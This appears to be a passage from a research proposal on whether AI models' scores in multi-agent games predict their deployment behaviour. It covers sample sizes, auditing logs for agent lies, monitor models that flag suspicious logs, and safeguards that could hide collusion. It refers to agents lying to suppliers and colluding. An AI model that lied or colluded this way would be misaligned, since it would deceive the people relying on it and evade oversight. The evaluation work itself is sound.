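Each model provides one data point for this comparison, however many games it plays. If the true correlation between scores and behaviour is 0.6, the study needs about 20 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.4, it needs about 47 models. Models from the same developer are likely to resemble each other, so the study would need more models or a wide range of developers.

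The audits also have to be large. If an agent lies in one opportunity out of 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 opportunities will contain about 10 lies on average, but could contain as few as 4 or as many as 17 by chance. For rarer behaviour, a monitoring model could pick out suspicious logs for people to read. Auditors would also need to check a random sample of the remaining logs to estimate how many cases the monitor missed.

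Safeguards could hide a real relationship between game scores and behavior in deployment. If a company learns that a model colludes in games, it may give the model fewer permissions and watch it more closely. The model then behaves well in deployment, and its bad score looks like a false alarm. Withholding the scores from the company until the audits end would reduce this problem, but the evaluator couldn't responsibly hide evidence of a serious danger. The study should therefore set a threshold for early disclosure and record the safeguards in every deployment.

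The researchers should also compare the games with predictors that are easier to obtain. They could first predict each model's behaviour from its general capability and its results on single-agent safety tests, then see whether adding the game scores improves the prediction for models that they left out of the analysis. If it doesn't, the games may still reveal new kinds of failure, but companies would have little reason to use the scores when choosing a model.

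Game scores could rank models correctly but still be far from the rates seen in deployment. Suppose three models lie to suppliers in 20%, 10% and 2% of games, but in 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.02% of real opportunities. The ranking is the same, but the game rates are a hundred times higher. If that ratio also held for new models and other kinds of work, evaluators could use it to forecast deployment rates from game results. If the ratio varied widely, they could use the scores to compare models but not to predict how often they would lie.
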